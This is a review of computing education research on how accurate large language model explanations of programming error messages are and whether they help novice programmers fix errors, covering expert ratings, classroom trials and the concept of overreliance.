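# Language model explanations of programming errors and novice overreliance

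## Why beginners struggle with error messages, and what relying on AI help means

When a program contains a mistake, the software that translates or runs it often stops and prints a short error message. Beginners find these messages hard to understand, and many now paste them, together with their code, into a large language model, an AI system (such as the one behind ChatGPT) trained on large amounts of text and code to answer requests in fluent prose. The model replies with an explanation of the error and often with repaired code. Since 2022, computing education researchers have studied how often these explanations are right, whether beginners repair their programs faster with them, what beginners can do once the help is gone, and whether anyone notices when an explanation is wrong. Most of the studies concern novices, meaning people in or near a first programming course, which universities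 commonly call CS1.

### Errors with and without a message

A programming error message is the text that a compiler or interpreter prints when it cannot translate or run a program. A compiler translates the whole program before any of it runs, while an interpreter executes the code more directly. According to Santos and Becker (2024), these messages appear when the code contains a syntax or spelling mistake, or when a running program reaches a condition from which it cannot recover.

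A syntax error is a violation of the language's grammar. For example, the Python line `print("Hello"` lacks its closing parenthesis, so Python prints an error message and runs nothing. A runtime error occurs when grammatical code fails while running. For example, a program that averages a list of marks by dividing their sum by the number of marks works until someone gives it an empty list, when it halts with the message "division by zero".

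A logic error is a mistake in code that runs but does the wrong thing. Suppose a student writes `a + b / 2` for the average of two marks. Python divides before it adds, so for marks of 60 and 80 the program prints 100 instead of 70. No error message appears, because the line is valid Python.

Silent errors like these are common. Pettit, Homer and Gee (2017), in *Do Enhanced Compiler Error Messages Help Students?*, counted 36,050 programs that students in a CS1 course submitted to an automatic grader over eight semesters. About 48% ran but gave a wrong answer, while 17% failed to compile and 4% crashed. In roughly seven of every ten failed submissions, students had no error message to interpret and were told only that a test had failed. Students could compile at home before submitting, so compile errors were surely more common in their work than these figures suggest.

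### Why novices misread the messages

According to Becker, Glanville and colleagues (2016), in *Effective Compiler Error Message Enhancement for Novice Programming Students*, an error message should help the user get to a working program and understand the problem that led to the error. In a 2017 study, Titus Barik and colleagues tracked the eyes of 56 students working on Java code to test the suspicion that nobody reads these messages. The students did read them, according to the summary by Wilson (2021), in *Do Developers Read Compiler Error Messages?*, but found them about as hard to read as source code, and the harder the messages were to read, the worse the students did at fixing the errors.

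Beginners struggle with error messages partly because of the vocabulary. Python 3.6 prints "unexpected EOF while parsing" when a program ends before a bracket or block is complete. EOF stands for end of file, and parsing means working out the grammatical structure of the code, but a student three weeks into a course may know neither term. *Using Large Language Models to Enhance Programming Error Messages* (Leinonen, Reeves and colleagues, 2022) includes a small password checker in which the word `if` is capitalized by mistake. Python's `if` is lower-case, so the interpreter treats `If (...)` as a call to a function named "If" and the colon after it as the start of a type annotation, a feature few beginners have met. The resulting message, "illegal target for annotation", accurately describes where the parser got stuck but is useless to a student who capitalized a letter by accident. The tone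 of messages may also do harm. *The Human Factors Impact of Programming Error Messages* (Becker, Denny and colleagues, 2022) records that participants in a 2022 research seminar thought words like "illegal" and "fatal" were fine for experts but might frighten novices.

The line number can also mislead. A compiler reports the place where it detects a problem, and the mistake may be much earlier in the code. Tobias Kohn argued at the same seminar that many errors have no single location. If a program creates a variable as `total` and later uses it as `totl`, only the programmer knows which spelling is right.

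The number of error messages can also confuse beginners. One stray semicolon or brace can cause errors throughout a file, as *Syntax errors just aren't natural* (2014) notes, because the compiler misjudges the structure of everything that follows. Programmers call the later messages cascading errors. They don't point to real mistakes and disappear once the first error is fixed, so teachers advise students to fix that error and recompile before looking at the rest. A novice who hasn't heard this advice may change lines that were correct.

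### Rewriting the messages by hand

Attempts to help novices with better error messages go back to 1965 and the Fortran language. The usual approach is to reword or extend a message for beginners, which produces an "enhanced error message". Before language models, people wrote these messages by hand. A program between the compiler and the student recognized the original message by its wording, sometimes inspected the faulty line, and displayed the text prepared for that case. Writing the messages took so much work that tools covered few errors. Gild, a programming environment for Java beginners, had extra text for 51 of 347 possible errors, and another tool, Gauntlet, covered nine. Few developers of such tools checked whether the new wording changed what students did.

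In a controlled study, Denny, Luxton-Reilly and Carpenter (2014) randomly assigned 83 students to see either the compiler's own error messages or enhanced ones, which added an example of the error and showed how to correct it. The students wrote Java in CodeWrite, a web tool that supplies the first line of a method (a named block of code) and leaves the student to complete the body. According to Pettit and colleagues, the software recognized the error in about 92% of the submissions that failed to compile.

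The researchers compared the groups on consecutive failed submissions on an exercise, total failed submissions, and the number of attempts needed to fix three common syntax errors. They found no significant difference on any measure. Students with the enhanced messages made fewer failed submissions in total, but individuals varied so much that chance could account for the gap. The design may also have put the enhanced messages at a disadvantage, because they showed only one error at a time while the plain messages showed up to two, so some students in the control group could fix two mistakes at once. The null result from 83 students is evidence against a large benefit but does not rule out a modest one.

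By contrast, a 2016 study by Becker and colleagues found that students who saw enhanced error messages made fewer errors, and repeated the same error less often, than students who didn't. The study covered about 200 students and almost 50,000 errors. It used an editor called Decaf, which showed enhanced text for 30 Java error messages next to the originals.

Pettit and colleagues later also found no benefit from enhanced messages. Students in their course repeated the same error in 13.7% of cases after an ordinary compiler message and 14.0% after an enhanced one. The comparison was partly with earlier semesters, which is a weaker design than random assignment. Another complication was that 17 of the 28 students who answered a survey admitted to submitting a program at least once just to see the enhanced message. Yet 22 of the 28 said the messages helped them work out how to fix the problem.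 Students' liking for an explanation is evidently poor evidence that it changes their behavior.

Later experiments narrowed the disagreement somewhat. Becker, Goslin and Glanville (2018) found that students corrected more errors with enhanced messages, but their scores and the number of submissions that failed to compile did not change. They concluded that the effect exists but is weak, so whether a study detects it depends on what is measured. Denny, Prather and Becker (2020) found that messages written according to published guidelines significantly shortened debugging times for students in the very early stages of learning a new language. Enhanced messages may also have benefits that error counts don't capture. In *The effect of automated error message feedback on undergraduate physics students*, first-year students who used a tool that put Python's messages into plain English reported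 much less frustration and anxiety, though the study did not establish whether they learned more.

In 2019 Becker and eleven colleagues reviewed research on programming error messages, drawing on 330 papers dating back to 1965. Their review made ten recommendations, listed in Wilson (2021), including more readable wording, a positive tone, and the inclusion of examples, hints or solutions. The evidence that such changes help was mixed. *Dcc --help* (2023), which introduces a tool built on a language model, describes the earlier results as inconclusive and adds that hand-written texts cannot cover the range of errors students make. So when language models arrived, the benefit of the enhanced messages they had to improve on was not firmly established. A few researchers have instead tried teaching students to use the existing messages. *Teaching Programming Error Message Understanding* (Bouvier,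 Lovellette and colleagues, 2024), a study of 1,061 students, found that a lesson of one class period improved their ability to use error messages.

### What a language model adds

Leinonen and colleagues were the first to study using language models to explain error messages. They gave Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained further on Python code, a faulty program and its error message, and asked for an explanation in plain English. Older tools relied on the wording of the message, and sometimes the student's code, and could only return explanations that someone had written in advance. A language model takes the entire program as input and generates an explanation for that program. It can use the student's variable names and connect a message at line 40 to a missing brace at line 12. It can also work without an error message, so a student can ask it about a logic error.

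To explain a logic error, however, the model needs information about what the program is meant to do. The line `a + b / 2` is a mistake only if the student wanted an average. In a study of programs from more than 4,000 high-school students, Kohn could not be sure what caused many of the errors because the programs' goals were unknown.

A language model's explanation of an error can be false, whereas a compiler message, however obscure, follows from fixed rules and reflects a real conflict in the code. For the password checker with the capitalized `If`, Codex attributed the error to indentation and recommended moving the code four spaces to the right. A student who followed that advice would still have a broken program, and perhaps a new misconception about indentation. Leinonen and colleagues noticed that the wrong explanations sounded as confident as the right ones. Novices are badly placed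 to tell them apart because, as *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) argues, fluent text may persuade learners most where they know least.

### Overreliance, underreliance and calibrated trust

Psychologists and engineers developed a vocabulary for this problem while studying autopilots and other automation. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. A student may doubt a chatbot's answer but copy it anyway because the assignment is due in ten minutes. So a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for watching what people do, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, their review of 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice.

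Overreliance, in its first meaning, is acting on AI help that is wrong. One of Lee and See's examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The novice who re-indents the password checker makes the same kind of mistake, with less serious consequences. The opposite failure is underreliance, which is rejecting or ignoring help that is right, as when a student dismisses correct advice to write `if` in lower case.

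Overreliance has a second meaning, which is relying on help so much that one's own skill does not develop, even if the help is always correct. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) call this "overdependence" and use "overreliance" only for failures of judgment in particular instances. They write that the two can occur together and reinforce each other, but that either can also occur alone. Students worry about both. One student quoted in *Scaffolding Metacognition in Programming Education* (2025) feared that people who prompt before thinking "wouldn't learn anything and might absorb wrong information without noticing".

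Calibrated trust rises and falls with how likely the help is to be right in each case. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the system can do, and "resolution" for how finely that trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A student who correctly believes that a model is usually right is well calibrated on average but may still accept every wrong explanation it produces. To do better, the student needs some way to tell doubtful explanations from sound ones.

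This way of thinking does not suit every use of AI. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) argues that a student drafting an essay receives no discrete recommendation to accept or reject, and has no clear signal of whether the AI's output is correct. Programming errors fit better, because the student can make the suggested change and run the program. But running the program tests only the change, not the explanation that came with it, and a program that now compiles may still contain a logic error.

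The two meanings of overreliance call for different experiments. To study the acceptance of wrong help, researchers must show novices wrong explanations, either planted or produced by the model, and record what the novices do. To study lost learning, they need a withdrawal test, in which they provide help for a while, remove it, and measure what the novices can do alone, preferably against a group that never had it. A result on one does not settle the other, because students whose assistant is never wrong might still finish the course unable to debug, and students who accept a wrong explanation might still finish as capable as their peers.

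## Expert ratings of language model explanations

The most direct way to check these explanations for accuracy is to have experienced programming teachers read them. Researchers collect faulty programs, generate an explanation for each, and answer a fixed list of questions about it, usually with yes or no. The results depend heavily on the model and on the information it receives.

### From error to explanation

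A language model works only from the text it is sent, called the prompt. For a programming error, the prompt can contain the error message, the student's source code, the assignment text, the results of any failed tests and an instruction about the form of the answer. Tools made for courses assemble the prompt for students, who otherwise have to write it themselves in a general chatbot and may leave out something important.

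*Dcc --help* describes one such tool, which the University of New South Wales built into DCC, its C compiler for beginners. In one example, a program should fill an array of ten numbers, but its loop starts at position 1, so position 0 never receives a value. The program then prints position 0. A standard compiler reports no error, and the program prints 0. DCC stops the program, prints a hand-written message about an uninitialized variable, and shows the line where it happened. It then prompts the student to type `dcc --help` for an AI-generated explanation.

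If the student does so, the tool builds a prompt that the student never sees. The prompt includes the whole program, DCC's message and the line number, but not the assignment text. If the error occurred while the program was running, the prompt also includes the values of the variables when the program stopped. It casts the model as a tutor and includes the instructions "Do not fix the program. Do not provide code." The ban on code is repeated at the end. The tool sends the prompt to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and the reply appears in the student's terminal under a warning that it may be wrong.

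For the array program, the reply correctly explained that `numbers[0]` had no value. It also included the suggestion to add `numbers[0] = 0;` before the print statement, which violated the instruction not to provide code. This fix left the loop unchanged, but the student's real mistake was probably starting it at 1 instead of 0. The developers published this reply as their example of the tool's output.

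In its first ten weeks, the tool produced 64,119 explanations at a total cost of $104, and 93% of the 2,565 students in two courses used it at least once. Almost half of the use was between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m., when teaching staff were not readily available.

### How often the explanations are right

The first ratings were low. Leinonen and colleagues chose nine Python error messages that earlier research had found especially hard to read and wrote three programs that triggered each one. Codex generated three replies per program, and two researchers who had taught introductory programming rated all 81 replies. They found a correct explanation in 48% of the replies and a correct fix in 33%.

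Accuracy varied widely by error message. The raters accepted 83% of the explanations of "can't assign to function call" but only 11% of those for "unexpected EOF while parsing", the message for an unfinished program. Accuracy also depended on temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a reply. At a temperature of zero, between 56% and 78% of explanations were correct, depending on the type of program. At the default of 0.7, the range was 33% to 47%.

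The developers of *Dcc --help* used errors that students had actually made. They drew 400 explanations at random from the tool's records, half of them for compile-time errors (found before the program runs) and half for run-time errors. Three of the developers and a student researcher with teaching experience then rated them:

| Reviewers' judgment of the explanation | Compile-time errors | Run-time errors |
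|---|---|---|
| Conceptually accurate | 90% | 75% |
| Free of inaccuracies | 78% | 53% |
| Guidance would solve the problem | 93% | 66% |
| Relevant to the error | 92% | 75% |
| Complete | 72% | 39% |
| Included solution code | 48% | 49% |

The developers think run-time errors were harder because the right explanation depends on what the program did before it failed. For compile-time errors, the guidance would have solved the problem in 93% of cases, but 22% of the explanations contained an inaccuracy. A student could therefore follow a partly wrong explanation, get a working program, and come away with a false idea about C. The reviewers agreed only moderately on most of the questions, so small differences between figures in the table mean little.

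Some of the variation between studies comes from the prompt. Santos, Prasad and Becker (2023) compared explanations generated with and without the faulty code. According to *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants for Code Comprehension* (2025), adding the code raised the share of perfect fixes from 11% to 78%. Many different mistakes can produce the same error message, so the message alone may not identify the mistake.

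In *Debugging Without Error Messages*, Salmon, Hammer and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 the code of 40 faulty student programs without the error messages. Three raters judged 70.8% of its explanations useful and 29.2% misleading. The useful share is well below the C tool's 90% accuracy on compile-time errors, although the two studies used different programs and questions. Error messages may help a model find the error even when they confuse beginners.

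*Addressing Compiler Errors* (Widjojo and Treude, 2023) found that GPT-4 successfully explained all 100 compiler errors in its collection when the prompt included both the code and the error message. With both included, the wording of the question mattered less than it had for GPT-3.5.

Logic errors are a different test because they produce no error message. In *Decoding Logic Errors*, MacNeil, Denny and colleagues (2024) wrote three short C functions and made four versions of each, one correct and three with one planted bug each. They asked 964 students in a first-year course to find any errors, then gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 the same task, collecting 30 answers from each model for every version. On the faulty versions, students identified the bug 34.5% of the time, GPT-3 87.3% and GPT-4 99.2%.

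The scoring favored long answers because an answer counted as correct if it named the planted bug, even if it also listed several bugs that weren't there. GPT-4's answers averaged 129 words, while the students' averaged 39. A student reading one of GPT-4's lists would still have had to work out which bug was real.

### Comparison with teachers' hints

An accurate explanation may still be poor teaching. In *Howzat?*, Brown, Weill-Tessier and colleagues (2024) asked experienced Java teachers to compare next-step hints, short texts meant to help a stuck student continue without giving away the solution. The researchers took four programs by stuck novices from a large database of beginners' code and collected 25 hints for each. Twenty came from four language models, each used with five prompts, and the researchers, also experienced teachers, wrote the other five.

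The judges saw two hints at a time, without knowing their sources, and picked the better one. Software turned these choices into a ranking for each program. The study recruited 44 teachers, but the rankings use only the choices of the 35 who judged the four programs that had enough judges.

GPT-4's hints ranked highest on average, and the human hints ranked second, ahead of those from GPT-3.5, Gemini and Mixtral. With the most successful prompt, the model first inferred what task the student was attempting, then used that answer to write a hint. Neither the models nor the human hint writers were told what the assignment was. Each pairing of a model with a prompt produced only four hints, so the results are stronger evidence about the models overall than about particular pairings.

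The judges preferred hints of 80 to 160 words that a 14-year-old could read. Length and reading level predicted a hint's rank better than whether it contained an error, possibly because the judges missed some of the errors. They took about 46 seconds to choose between two hints totaling 500 words, which would take about two minutes to read in full. Brown and colleagues point out that judges met the same hints repeatedly and could reasonably reject an overlong one at a glance. Even so, the rankings are better evidence of which hints teachers like than of which are correct.

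### What goes wrong

The worst explanations name the wrong cause. One program that Leinonen and colleagues gave to Codex ended with `while True:` and had no loop body, but Codex recommended adding spaces to the start of each line. When a quotation mark was missing, Codex often failed to identify which end of the text lacked it, and sometimes attributed the error to the parentheses. GPT-3.5's explanations in the C compiler were better, but they occasionally pointed to the wrong line.

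An explanation can also identify the problem and then recommend a faulty repair. One of the Java programs in *Howzat?* tried to check whether the user had typed one of several letters, but the condition was malformed. Several hints proposed code like `letter.equals('a')`. In Java, single quotes mark a character and double quotes mark a string. Because `letter` was a string, it could never equal the character `'a'`, so the condition would be false whatever the user typed. A student who took this advice would fix the compiler error but introduce a logic error that the compiler doesn't report.

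GPT-4 also often found fault with correct programs. When MacNeil and colleagues gave the models the correct versions of their three functions, GPT-3 accepted the code in 71 of 90 answers and GPT-4 in only 19. (The paper's text gives GPT-4's rate as 42.2%, but its own counts come to 21%.) For a correct function that counts the zeros in an array, GPT-4 listed six "bugs", including a lack of comments and an inconsistently capitalized name. Students recognized correct code 92.8% of the time, although the researchers counted a blank response as a judgment that the code was correct.

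The prompts may have encouraged this, since all of them asked the model to list errors or issues, if any, and one also asked for "potential problems". But students who suspect their program is broken ask much the same thing. A beginner whose program is already correct could spend hours working through such a list, or learn to ignore the model's advice altogether.

Some advice is correct but of little use to a beginner. The lowest-ranked hint for one program in *Howzat?* recommended `StringBuilder`, a Java tool for assembling text efficiently, to a student whose loop never ran for most inputs. Salmon and colleagues found irrelevant remarks about Python 3 in some of GPT-3.5's explanations. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants for Code Comprehension* lists redundant content among the problems that remain when the prompt includes the code.

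Models also gave away solutions. About half of the C compiler's explanations contained code that reviewers considered too much help, despite the explicit ban. Several of the "hints" in *Howzat?* contained exact solutions. In *How useful do teachers find error message explanations generated by AI?*, a pilot study for the Raspberry Pi Foundation, Veronica Cucuiat interviewed eight secondary school teachers who had tried a code editor with explanations from GPT-3.5. The prompt asked the model to explain the error as a teacher would to a 12-year-old and didn't mention a fix, but every explanation came with a possible code solution. The teachers wanted the editor to remove the solution or delay it. All eight also saw at least one explanation with invalid content.

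The team behind the C compiler tried to change this behavior by training the model further. In *Towards Pedagogical LLMs with Supervised Fine Tuning for Computing Education*, Vassar, Renzella and colleagues (2024) started with 2,500 questions and answers from their course forums. Tutors kept 528 pairs, using criteria that included whether the answer was correct, was self-contained and offered suggestions instead of solutions. After training on these pairs, GPT-3.5 tended to ask questions, such as how the student might make sure that every variable gets a value. The researchers compared its replies to 50 student questions with those of other models but had not yet rated them with the method they used for the original tool. The newer GPT-4o, without this training, gave replies so long that they overwhelmed the terminal.

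### Which errors remain with stronger models

Codex, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old. Their accuracy figures date from 2022 to 2024, and current models are much less likely to mistake a missing line of code for an indentation error. But a course may not use the strongest model available. *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (Heickal and Lan, 2026) used the small model GPT-4o mini in an introductory Python course in autumn 2025 because of the cost of serving a large class.

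The prompt contained the problem description, the student's code and a request for a brief hint about one important issue. GPT-4.1 rated 92.5% of the 442 hints helpful, 5.4% vague and 2.0% incorrect, and none revealed a solution. These results are much better than those of the earlier studies, but the rater was another language model, which may overlook the same mistakes as the model it is judging.

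For some failed submissions, GPT-4o mini also had to supply a test case, meaning an input and the correct output, that would expose the student's error. The researchers checked these by running them, so the results didn't depend on a judge. They found that 66% were valid. The instructors' reference solution failed another 24%, as did the student's program, which suggests that the expected output was wrong. The remaining 10% revealed no problem in the student's code. Working out an exact output is harder than describing a likely mistake, so the hints were probably wrong less often than the test cases. Still, because the model so often gave the wrong output, it may have misunderstood more programs than the 2.0% suggests. Heickal and Lan propose filtering out invalid test cases before students see them.

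A more capable model does not help when the prompt lacks necessary information. In *Howzat?*, the top-ranked hint for a Java program that checked for palindromes came from GPT-4. It correctly pointed to the faulty loop and the faulty comparison, then asked whether the program should handle both upper and lower case. Whether "Anna" counts as a palindrome depends on the assignment, which GPT-4 did not have. Similarly, two of the six problems that GPT-4 reported as bugs in the zero-counting function could cause real failures on unusual inputs, but a first-year exercise may not require students to handle them. A stronger model can identify more such possibilities, but without the assignment it cannot reliably tell which ones matter.

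Courses also impose rules that do not appear in the code. If an assignment asks students to sort a list without Python's built-in `sort`, a model may reasonably recommend `sort` when the prompt omits that rule. If a student has misread the task, the model may infer the wrong goal from the code and help the student reach it. Including the assignment text in the prompt should prevent many of these errors, and Leinonen and colleagues suggested trying this, perhaps with a sample solution. An instructor could also add what the class has covered. The teachers in the Raspberry Pi Foundation pilot wanted explanations to use keywords from the concepts they were teaching.

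### Whether novices can use them

Expert raters are poor substitutes for novices because they can already see what is wrong with the code. In *Howzat?*, the judges also had notes describing the errors in each program. A novice has to understand the explanation, decide whether to believe it and turn it into a change in the code without knowing the answer. Brown and colleagues did not ask students to rank the hints because they doubted that students could understand someone else's faulty program well enough. They acknowledge that students might prefer shorter hints or more explanation than teachers do.

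*Dcc --help* did not test whether students understood the explanations or used them to fix their errors. Heavy use of the tool is weak evidence of either, since students may return to it because it gives them code. Accuracy alone does not ensure that explanations help. Santos and Becker gave students GPT-4 explanations with no major inaccuracies, and these outperformed the compiler's own messages on only one of six tasks.

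## Experiments on whether explanations help novices fix errors

Researchers test whether an explanation helps by showing it to some students and the ordinary error message to others, then comparing how the two groups repair their programs. The largest trial of this kind found a clear benefit from explanations written by a language model, but a smaller one found almost none.

### Students' own errors in live courses

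*A Large Scale RCT on Effective Error Messages in CS1* (Wang, Mitchell and Piech, 2024) reports a randomized trial in a free online programming course with 8,762 students from 146 countries. The trial compared standard error messages with several alternatives. Some came from earlier research on enhanced messages, some drew on the course's discussion forum, and one of OpenAI's GPT models wrote others in real time.

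The GPT messages helped most. Students who saw them repeated an error on their next attempt 23.1% less often than students with standard messages, and they resolved an error in 34.8% fewer additional attempts. The benefit did not differ significantly between demographic or socioeconomic groups. (In an earlier abstract, Wang and colleagues gave slightly higher figures, 23.5% and 36.1%, which is why the second number sometimes appears as 36%.)

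Both figures are relative. If students with standard messages repeated an error 40 times in every 100, a 23.1% reduction would bring that to about 31. If they needed another three attempts to fix an error, students with GPT messages would need about two.

This trial is large and randomized, which makes it the best evidence that a language model's explanation changes what novices do next. But an error can disappear because the student understood it, copied a repair or deleted the line that caused it. Distinguishing these requires testing students after the explanations are withdrawn, as in trials of GPT-4 compiler hints in a C# course.

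Heickal and Lan found weaker evidence in the same direction in their Python course. Each time one of the 215 students submitted a program that failed, the software returned the results of the instructor's tests, along with a hint from GPT-4o mini, a test case from GPT-4o mini, or nothing else. Students who received hints had 2.33 times the odds of eventually solving the problem compared with students who received no AI feedback.

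These students' odds of success were 2.33 times as high with hints. If 80% of students would solve a problem without a hint, about 90% would solve it with one. Heickal and Lan describe the students as more than twice as likely to succeed, but the 2.33 figure compares odds, not probabilities. The hints also sped students up slightly, making them about 9% more likely to reach a correct solution at any given attempt.

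After a hint, 34.5% of next submissions passed more tests than the one before, compared with 31.4% without AI feedback, but the difference was not significant. The AI-generated test cases showed no reliable benefit. Even valid ones were not associated with fewer later submissions, perhaps because beginners lack the debugging skill to trace a failing example to its cause. Heickal and Lan call all these results associations because the software gave feedback only to students whose programs had failed.

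### Six faulty C programs

Santos and Becker (2024), in *Not the Silver Bullet*, ran a more tightly controlled experiment. They gave 106 students six faulty C programs to repair. For each program, a student saw one of three messages, chosen at random: the compiler's own, one written by an expert, or a GPT-4 explanation. The main measure was time-to-fix, the time from first seeing the faulty program to submitting a working one.

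Students repaired the program significantly faster with GPT-4's explanation than with the compiler's message on only one of the six tasks. On another, they were about 15 seconds slower. They were significantly faster with the handwritten messages than with GPT-4's explanations on four tasks according to the paper's table of repair times, but on five according to its conclusion.

Each of GPT-4's messages contained the right fix, so wrong answers don't explain its poor results, but students still had to find the fix in the text. Some compiler messages are already clear enough that an explanation adds little. For example, if a C program tries to change a variable declared with `const`, the widely used compiler GCC reports an "assignment of read-only variable", names the variable and points to the line. A student who knows what "read-only" means can start editing at once, possibly before another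 student has finished reading a paragraph of explanation.

The handwritten messages set a high standard but are not a practical alternative, because Santos and Becker knew in advance which six mistakes their students would face. But the result shows that novices can repair programs faster when the messages are worded well enough, and that GPT-4's messages usually did not meet that bar in this experiment.

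### Shorter and longer rewrites

Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026), in *Beyond the Traceback*, tested whether the style of an explanation matters. They recruited 103 people with some Python experience through Prolific, a paid-study website. Each participant received one faulty Python program and either Python's own error message or one of two rewrites by Llama 3.1 8B, a language model small enough to run on a single machine.

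For the shorter style, which they call "pragmatic", the researchers asked the model for a single paragraph of about 20 to 25 words that named the type of error and the line, gave the cause and hinted at a fix without including corrected code. For the longer style, which they call "contingent", they asked for three to five supportive sentences, including a guess at what the programmer had meant to do, such as "Did you mean to...?"

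Participants had three attempts to repair the program, and the editor restored the original code after each failure. A repair counted only if the program also passed a set of hidden tests. Nobody could copy or paste text in the browser, which made it harder to ask another AI system for help.

The researchers measured skill with eight multiple-choice questions about debugging. They classed people with six or more correct answers as experts and people with three or fewer as novices. Those in between counted as novices if they had used Python for less than five years. Only 38 of the 103 participants were classed as novices, and some of them may have had far more experience than a student in a first course.

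| Message | Lower-skill participants who fixed the program | Higher-skill participants who fixed the program | Average time of those who succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python's own | 6 of 13 (46%) | 15 of 22 (68%) | 416 seconds |
| Short rewrite | 7 of 13 (54%) | 18 of 22 (82%) | 325 seconds |
| Long rewrite | 5 of 12 (42%) | 19 of 21 (90%) | 424 seconds |

None of the differences in repair was statistically significant. In the lower-skill group, the number of people who succeeded with each rewrite differed by only one from the number who succeeded with Python's own message. Moraru and colleagues designed the longer style for less experienced programmers, but the more skilled group did best with it. With so few people, this reversal may be due to chance.

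The repair times are no clearer, because they varied enormously within each group and cover only the people who succeeded. The paper says the longer rewrites reduced repair time, but repairs took 8 seconds longer on average with them than with the standard message. A few extra sentences take perhaps 20 seconds to read, so reading time cannot explain much of the gap of almost 100 seconds between the two rewrites.

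The study was too small to show whether the rewritten messages helped. Across both skill groups, 60% of participants repaired the program with Python's message, 71% with the short rewrite and 73% with the long one. A standard calculation suggests that a trial would need about 270 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 71%. With 35 people per group, the researchers could expect to detect only a rise from 60% to roughly 90%.

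*Beyond the Traceback* (Moraru, 2025), the master's thesis on which the 2026 paper builds, called the trends promising and attributed the lack of statistical significance to the small sample. The 2026 paper interprets the same data as a gap between how good an explanation feels and how much it helps. The data are compatible with both a useful benefit and no benefit.

An explanation plausibly helps most when the original error message is misleading, though the groups compared here were tiny. One of the four programs opened a string with three quotation marks and closed it with two. Python reported a line about 20 lines below the mistake, whereas the rewrites identified the correct line. Three of the nine people who saw Python's message fixed the program, compared with 11 of the 17 who saw a rewrite. On a program that used square brackets where Python needs parentheses, Python's message already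 pointed to the right line, and the rewrites had no advantage. Seven of nine people fixed that program with Python's message and 11 of 17 with a rewrite.

### Feedback on every submission

In another classroom study, students with AI feedback made more attempts. In *Enhancing Programming Error Messages in Real Time with Generative AI*, Kimmel, Gipson and colleagues (2024) added GPT-4 to Athene, the automatic grader used at Abilene Christian University. They turned it on for one extra-credit assignment to write a program that breaks a number into its prime factors. GPT-4 commented on each submission, whether the program had failed to compile, crashed or printed the wrong answer.

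The 42 students who attempted the problem submitted an average of 6.4 times, significantly more than students in any of the previous ten years, although Kimmel and colleagues had expected fewer submissions than usual. The study compared these students with earlier classes rather than randomizing them, so differences between the classes may explain part of the rise. Students could also test their programs on their own computers, and Athene did not record those attempts.

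The feedback often lacked detail. The prompt prohibited answers, code and "straightforward instructions", and GPT-4 received the student's program but not the assignment text. In the paper's example, the program had passed 1 of 51 tests because its output lacked an opening parenthesis. GPT-4 detected this but wrote as if to a teacher, advising the reader to "ask the student to review the output formatting of their code". Eight of the nine students who answered a follow-up survey complained that the feedback was vague. One recalled being advised to check "my loop" in a program that had two loops.

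The number of submissions is a poor measure of how hard the repair was, so more submissions don't necessarily mean that students struggled more. Submitting was the only way to get another comment from GPT-4, which gave students a reason to submit before they thought their program was right. One student described submitting repeatedly to find out what was missing. Pettit and colleagues had reported the same behavior with enhanced compiler messages.

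### Why the results differ

Wang and colleagues counted attempts, while Santos and Becker timed repairs, and this difference may explain much of the apparent conflict between their results. Suppose one student gets a terse message, makes three quick guesses and succeeds on the third after 40 seconds. Another reads an explanation for half a minute, makes one change and succeeds after 45 seconds. The explanation cut attempts by two-thirds but made the repair five seconds slower. The same kind of explanation could therefore produce both results.

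Message length is consistent with this account, since 60 words take about 15 seconds to read at an ordinary speed, roughly the delay that Santos and Becker observed on one task. The order of the text may have added to the delay, because students in the GPT-4 condition saw the compiler's message before the explanation. Some may have started work on the program after reading only the compiler's message, which would have made their task much the same as that of the students who saw only that message. Others had to read a message they may not have understood before they reached the explanation.

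Students in the online course were also repairing programs they had written themselves, and they knew what each line was supposed to do. Santos and Becker's students, like the Prolific participants, first had to make sense of someone else's code. This took time whichever message they saw, and differences in how quickly people read code can hide a modest benefit from an explanation.

A set of four or six programs also covers only a few kinds of error. If explanations help a lot with some errors and slightly delay the repair of others, the overall result depends on which errors the researchers choose. Thousands of students working on their own programs make a much broader mix of errors, in proportions closer to those a teacher would see. Wang and colleagues' result is therefore more relevant than an average over a few planted errors when deciding whether to put explanations into a course.

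Statistical power explains some of the disagreement but not all of it. Santos and Becker had 106 students and three kinds of message, so only about 35 students saw each kind on each program. They could easily have missed a small advantage for GPT-4 over the compiler. But groups of that size were large enough to show that handwritten messages beat GPT-4's on four tasks. If GPT-4's messages had beaten the compiler's by the same margin, the experiment would probably have detected the difference on more than one task.

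The strength of the model is a less convincing explanation. GPT-4 gave the right fix every time in Santos and Becker's experiment but still saved little time, while hints from the much smaller GPT-4o mini were associated with more solved problems in Heickal and Lan's course. Today's models would make fewer mistakes than Llama 3.1 8B, but a more accurate model could not have improved on GPT-4's fixes, which were already correct. A better model might still help by writing more selectively and putting the important point first. None of these experiments compared models while keeping the programs and the instructions the same, so the effect of a better model on repair is unknown.

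Explanations probably save novices some failed guesses, particularly when the original message is obscure or points to the wrong place, but reading the explanation may use up the time saved. A trial could test this directly by recording how many attempts students made and how long they took to fix their own errors.

### Liking an explanation and repairing faster

Students usually prefer explanations from a language model to ordinary error messages, even when their repairs are no faster. Three of the experiments collected both opinions and a measure of performance:

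| Study and message | Repair performance | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Santos and Becker, GPT-4 | Faster than the compiler's message on 1 of 6 tasks | 0.69 points above the compiler's message |
| Santos and Becker, handwritten | Faster than GPT-4 on 4 of 6 tasks | 1.27 points above the compiler's message |
| Moraru and colleagues, short rewrite | 71% fixed the program, against 60% with Python's message (not significant) | Significantly better on 6 of 8 rating questions |
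| Moraru and colleagues, long rewrite | 73% fixed the program, against 60% with Python's message (not significant) | Significantly better on 3 of 8 rating questions |
| Kimmel and colleagues, GPT-4 | More submissions than in any of the previous ten years | 23 of 33 students wanted AI help again |

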